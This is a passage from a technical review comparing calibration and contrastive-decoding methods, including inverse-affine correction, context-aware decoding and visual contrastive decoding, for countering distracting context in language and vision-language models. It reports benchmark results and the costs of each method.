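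This works badly if the correct answers in the batch are unbalanced. On the AMBER benchmark, for instance, only 34% of the correct answers are "Yes". Even a perfect model would have a low average probability for "Yes", and the correction would treat this as a bias and push uncertain answers towards "Yes".

Both methods also need a list of possible answers. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, could apply contextual calibration to only 400 of the 2,040 items in their benchmark because the method required single-token answers.

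### Inverse-affine correction

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the margin with the added text was roughly a · m_0 + b, where m_0 is the margin without it. *Inverse-affine correction* solves this relation for the original margin:

m_cal = (m_c − b) / a

With a slope of 0.55 and an intercept of −1.05, a margin of 1.5 falls to about −0.23. The correction adds 1.05 and divides by 0.55 to recover the original 1.5.

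The researchers estimated *a* and *b* on one part of each benchmark and tested the correction on the rest. They also applied the values estimated on POPE to the other benchmarks. The model was again LLaVA. A flip is a change in the sign of the margin.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with text | Corrected | Corrected with values from POPE | Accuracy without text | Flips, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
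| POPE | 78.0% | 84.6% | – | 86.1% | 16.6% → 6.1% |
| AMBER | 74.9% | 79.7% | 80.1% | 82.7% | 29.2% → 13.6% |
| MME | 68.5% | 76.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% | 30.2% → 12.6% |
| GQA | 69.2% | 72.3% | 71.7% | 73.2% | 36.3% → 14.8% |

The correction recovered about four fifths of the lost accuracy on POPE and between three fifths and four fifths on the other benchmarks. Values estimated on POPE worked about as well on the other benchmarks as each benchmark's own values, but values estimated on AMBER raised accuracy on GQA by only one point.

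Dividing by *a* doesn't affect these accuracies, because dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of a margin. The corrected answer is "Yes" whenever m_c is greater than *b*, so for yes-or-no answers the method only moves the threshold from 0 to −1.05. In a separate test with a more neutral introduction to the sentence, correcting only for the shift gave 85.4% accuracy, and correcting for both shift and slope gave 85.5%. Correcting only for the slope left accuracy at 80.0%, the same as no correction. The slope does help in estimating *b*, and it is needed to restore the model's original confidence.

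The method applies the same threshold to every question, so it can't identify which answers the irrelevant text made wrong. It works because many of those answers have margins in the same narrow range. Flips remain where the text shifted an answer's margin by more or less than usual. Wang and colleagues suggest correcting only answers close to the boundary, where most flips occur.

The correction also depends on the format of the prompt. Moving the sentence from after the question to before it changed the intercept from −1.05 to −0.04. Keeping the old values would turn every "No" with an original margin between about −1.4 and 0 into a "Yes". With "True" and "False" as the answers, the intercept was positive, so the old correction would push in the wrong direction. For open GQA questions rewritten to ask whether a proposed answer was correct, the slope fell to 0.34 and the line fitted much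 less well (R² = 0.58).

A more basic limitation is that estimating *a* and *b* requires running questions both with and without the added text. If the question at hand can also be run without the text, that run gives m_0 directly, and no estimate is necessary. Wang and colleagues present the correction as a test of whether their straight line describes the distortion, and for LLaVA it does so fairly well. As a remedy, the correction would be useful mainly where the text can't be separated from the prompt in use but comparable prompts without it are available for calibration.

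### The sign of the contrast

A contrastive method runs the model on two versions of the input for every answer. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) defines *contrastive decoding* as choosing the next token by a weighted difference between two sets of logits. In *context-aware decoding*, one set comes from the prompt with the context and the other from the prompt without it. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives the formula as

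corrected logit = (1 + α) · logit with context − α · logit without context

For two answers, this means

corrected margin = m_c + α · (m_c − m_0)

The term in brackets is the change in the margin caused by the context. The sign of α determines whether the method increases or reduces that change. The table applies the formula to the same example, in which the correct "Yes" had a margin of 1.5 without the sentence and −0.23 with it.

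| α | Corrected margin | Answer | Influence of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | No | doubled |
| 0 | −0.23 | No | unchanged |
| −0.5 | 0.64 | Yes | halved |
| −1 | 1.50 | Yes | removed |

Context-aware decoding normally uses a positive α, such as the 0.9 in *Precise Information Control*, because it is meant for models that ignore a document and answer from memory. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) uses the same formula to make a model's final answer depend more on its written reasoning. A positive α would increase a distractor's effect. With α set to −1, the method gives exactly the answer the model would give if the context were deleted, but it takes two runs instead of one.

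The right sign for the contrast depends on whether the context should be trusted. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) criticises several of these methods for assuming that it should. The context may correct an outdated memory, but it may also be wrong or unrelated to the question when the model's memory is right. If the two agree, a strong contrast can spoil an answer that was already correct.

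### Contrast compared with a stricter instruction

*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) directly compares a contrastive method with a more forceful instruction, although the instruction tells the model to follow the context rather than ignore it. The study tested six models with up to 14 billion parameters on passages that contradict well-known facts. The standard instruction told the model to answer from the passage, and the stricter version told it to do so even if the passage contradicted its own knowledge.

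Their method, *factorized contrastive decoding*, compares the full prompt with two altered versions. One replaces the instruction with its opposite, and the other replaces the passage with an unrelated one:

score = ℓ + γ_D · (ℓ − ℓ_D) + γ_E · (ℓ − ℓ_E)

Here ℓ is a token's log-probability under the full prompt, ℓ_D is its log-probability with the opposite instruction, and ℓ_E is its log-probability with the unrelated passage. The strengths were γ_D = 1.0 and γ_E = 0.5.

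| Prompt and method | NQ-Swap | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction | 56.9 | 63.6 |
| Strict instruction | 60.3 | 64.8 |
| Standard instruction with contrast | 64.9 | 70.0 |
| Strict instruction with contrast | 66.8 | 72.1 |

The NQ-Swap score measures overlap with the passage's answer, and the FaithEval score measures accuracy. The strict instruction raised the NQ-Swap score by less than half as much as the contrastive method did, and the FaithEval score by about a fifth as much. Using both worked best, so good wording still helped when combined with the contrastive method.

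The researchers also measured how far each part of the prompt moved the log-odds between the passage's answer and the memorised one. Across the models, replacing the passage typically moved them about seven times as far as reversing the instruction. Reversing the instruction still moved them by 1.4 to 8.4, enough to flip many answers.

The same arithmetic can strengthen an instruction's effect. When Lee and colleagues contrasted only the instruction, at a strength of 2, the average score on the contradictory passages rose from 60.3 to 66.0, with no change on ordinary passages that stated the true answer. The method could be applied to a relevance instruction by running the prompt with the instruction and with its opposite, then enlarging the difference. The study did not include irrelevant passages, so the benefit for distractors is unknown. The method would also increase any harm the instruction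 does.

### Setting the strength for each item

Ordinary context-aware decoding raised the average score on Lee and colleagues' contradictory passages by 7.8 points, but lowered it on ordinary passages by 2.1. In one example, the passage says that the United States won Olympic gold in ice hockey in 1960 and 1980. Asked for a year in which the team won, the model answered "1960" without the contrast and "not provided" with it. The contrast raises the scores of words that become more likely when the passage is added. If the model already knows the answer, the passage may hardly raise that answer's probability, and another response can score higher.

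Adaptive methods try to avoid this by changing the strength for each item or token. AdaCAD increases it when the context changes the answer probabilities more. In Lee and colleagues' tests, AdaCAD barely changed the score on ordinary passages (+0.1 points), but it raised the score on contradictory ones by only 3.2 points.

A large difference between the two sets of probabilities shows that the context had an effect, but not whether the effect was justified. *CoCoA* (2025) argues that such a difference can't distinguish meaningful signals from noise, and combines it with measures of the model's certainty. This problem matters especially for distractors, because the more an irrelevant sentence changes the probabilities, the more a method like AdaCAD would amplify its effect.

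*Adaptive contrastive decoding* (ACD), by contrast, was designed for irrelevant passages. It combines the logits with and without context, which for two answers gives

corrected margin = m_0 + w · (m_c − m_0)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is high when the model is uncertain without the context and certain with it, and low in the opposite case. This is the earlier formula with α = w − 1, so ACD can reduce the influence of context but not increase it. The method fails when a distractor makes the model confidently wrong.

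*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared ACD with prompting, fine-tuning and four other methods on up to 11 models. The passages were useful, contradictory or irrelevant. With useful and contradictory passages, an answer counted as a success if it followed the passage. With irrelevant passages, it had to match the answer the model gave without any passage, even if that answer was wrong.

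ACD helped with irrelevant passages but did worse with contradictory ones. Prompting had steadier results across the three kinds of passage. On the two more realistic datasets, no method did much better overall than the model did without intervention. The prompts were chosen from 12 candidates for each dataset, so the comparison tested careful prompt selection rather than one fixed relevance instruction.

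On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the best combination depends heavily on the goal. No other combination beat any of these on both measures.

| Model and method | Success with useful and contradictory passages | Success with irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned | 74.2% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, ACD | 67.7% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separate relevance check | 59.1% | 73.3% |

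The irrelevant passages were hard to dismiss because they came from the same Wikipedia page as the useful ones. A much smaller model that judged the passage's relevance as a separate task got the best result on them. That method needs no access to probabilities, but it was the worst of the three at using the useful passages.

### Visual contrastive decoding

*Visual contrastive decoding* applies the same idea to images. It runs the model once with the original image and once with a noisy copy, then increases the difference:

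corrected margin = m + α · (m − m_noisy)

The idea is that a model given a degraded image relies on predictions from language, such as a fork beside a plate. Subtracting these predictions should leave what comes from the original image.

The method is less suited to removing a distracting sentence. The sentence is in the prompt both times, so if it adds the same amount to both margins, that amount cancels in the brackets but remains in the first m. A positive α still increases the influence of the image, which is the wrong input to strengthen when the image itself is the distractor, as in the word-rating task.

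Even for its intended purpose, the method doesn't seem to work as described. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that a noisy image makes models answer "No" more often, so subtracting the noisy-image output pushes answers towards "Yes". To show that this has little to do with vision, they compared the method with adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The table shows accuracy on POPE questions about randomly chosen objects, with the share of "Yes" answers in brackets. Half of the correct answers are "Yes".

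| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen-VL-Chat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 87.1% (39%) | 86.7% (39%) | 85.9% (38%) |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6% (46%) | 89.2% (44%) | 87.7% (41%) |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% (40%) | 90.2% (46%) | 87.3% (42%) |

The sentence was better for one model and worse for two, without extra computation. It contains no information about any picture, so its gains come from correcting an overall shortage of "Yes" answers. On a harder set where LLaVA-1.5-7B already answered "Yes" 54% of the time, visual contrastive decoding raised that share to 63%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

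Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, examined individual questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered "Yes" and compared the method's effect on wrong and right answers. The method raised the margin of "Yes" over "No" by an average of 3.32 for wrong answers, almost as much as the 3.60 for right answers, and it pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "Yes". A useful correction would have lowered the margin for wrong answers.

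The model's hidden states contained the information needed to tell the two groups apart, since a simple classifier could detect from them whether the object was in the picture. But most of that information was also present in the run with the noisy image, so the subtraction removed it.

The researchers then replaced the contrast with one constant added to the margin of every question. The best constant gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for the unmodified model, and beat visual contrastive decoding and two related methods. They chose the constant on the same 9,000 questions they tested it on, but fitting a single number can't have inflated the result much. *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (2025) describes another failure. Noise sometimes doesn't produce the wrong guess, and the subtraction can then lower the probability of the correct answer.

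These experiments didn't add distracting text. Such text usually made LLaVA answer "No" more often on POPE, so visual contrastive decoding might well restore some of the lost accuracy there. It would do this by correcting the threshold, as the inverse-affine correction does, but it would need an extra run for every question and wouldn't estimate the shift the text caused.

### What item-level correction could achieve

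A constant can correct a general bias, but it can't distinguish questions that should use the context from those that shouldn't. The word ratings suggest how much making that distinction could help. Jiang and colleagues had models rate the concreteness of 954 abstract and 1,128 concrete words, with and without a photograph. Qwen2.5-VL rated abstract words more accurately without photographs (an RMSE of 0.765) and concrete words more accurately with them (0.821).

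Suppose a system showed the model the photograph only when the word was concrete. Its error over all the words would be

RMSE = √( (954 × 0.765² + 1,128 × 0.821²) / 2,082 ) ≈ 0.80

This is better than always showing the photograph (0.94) or never showing it (0.98). The same calculation gives less consistent results for the other models.

| Model | Never show the photograph | Always show it | Show it only for concrete words |
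|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| InternVL3 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Pixtral | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Three models would improve considerably, but Pixtral would do worse than under either simple policy, because photographs improved its ratings of abstract words and worsened its ratings of concrete ones. A rule for choosing when to use context therefore has to be tested on each model, as an instruction does.

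The harder problem is knowing which words are concrete. Jiang and colleagues sorted the words by human ratings, which are what the model is supposed to predict. A real system would need another method, such as using the model's own ratings without a picture, and would sort some words wrongly.

If the misclassified words were otherwise typical of their group, Qwen2.5-VL's error would rise to 0.87 with a fifth of the words misclassified, and the rule would still beat always showing the photograph until about 43% were misclassified. The misclassified words may not be typical, however, because most would probably be near the middle of the scale, where a photograph could have a different effect.

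An instruction to rate only the word itself applies to every item, so the ratings can reflect this distinction only if the model makes it. A conditional instruction, such as "use the picture only if the word names something visible", would require the model to sort the words itself.

### Costs, and two simpler rivals

All of these methods need the model's answer probabilities or logits, which users of commercial models may not be able to get.

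| Method | Needed in advance | Extra runs per question | Fixed list of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | A neutral input | None if the context is always the same, otherwise one | Yes |
| Batch calibration | A batch of similar questions | None | Yes |
| Inverse-affine correction | Questions run with and without the context | None | Yes |
| Context-aware decoding | A suitable α | One | No |
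| Factorized contrastive decoding | Two suitable strengths | Two | No |
| Visual contrastive decoding | A suitable α and type of noise | One | No |

Lee and colleagues found that their method takes 3.1 times as much computing time as ordinary generation. The calibration methods take less computing time, but users must estimate the correction again whenever the task or the prompt format changes. Sadrieh cites this as a reason to train models to be robust instead, since the original sensitivity returns as soon as the correction is removed.

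Training can be much more effective than an instruction, as it was with false descriptions of photographs, but it requires access to the weights and suitable training data. Calibration is more practical for someone who can see a model's probabilities but can't retrain it.

Deleting the context is simpler than either method. It restores the no-context answer exactly, takes a single run and works without access to probabilities. On POPE it would give 86.1% accuracy, compared with 84.6% after inverse-affine correction. When software can identify a distractor, such as a photograph left over from an earlier turn, calibration has no advantage over deleting the distractor.

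The case for calibration is stronger when the context might be useful, because deletion would discard the useful part too. But a correction that reduces the influence of all context equally would also weaken the useful part. The evidence that stronger fixes need calibration is also indirect. Contrastive methods clearly beat a stricter instruction at making models follow a passage, but none of these studies compared output calibration with a relevance instruction on the same distractors.

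Measurement may be most useful for finding what to delete. EXCISE, the method that Hong and colleagues tested on medical questions, already does this. It uses the decision margin to find the most influential sentence, then blocks it if it seems out of place.
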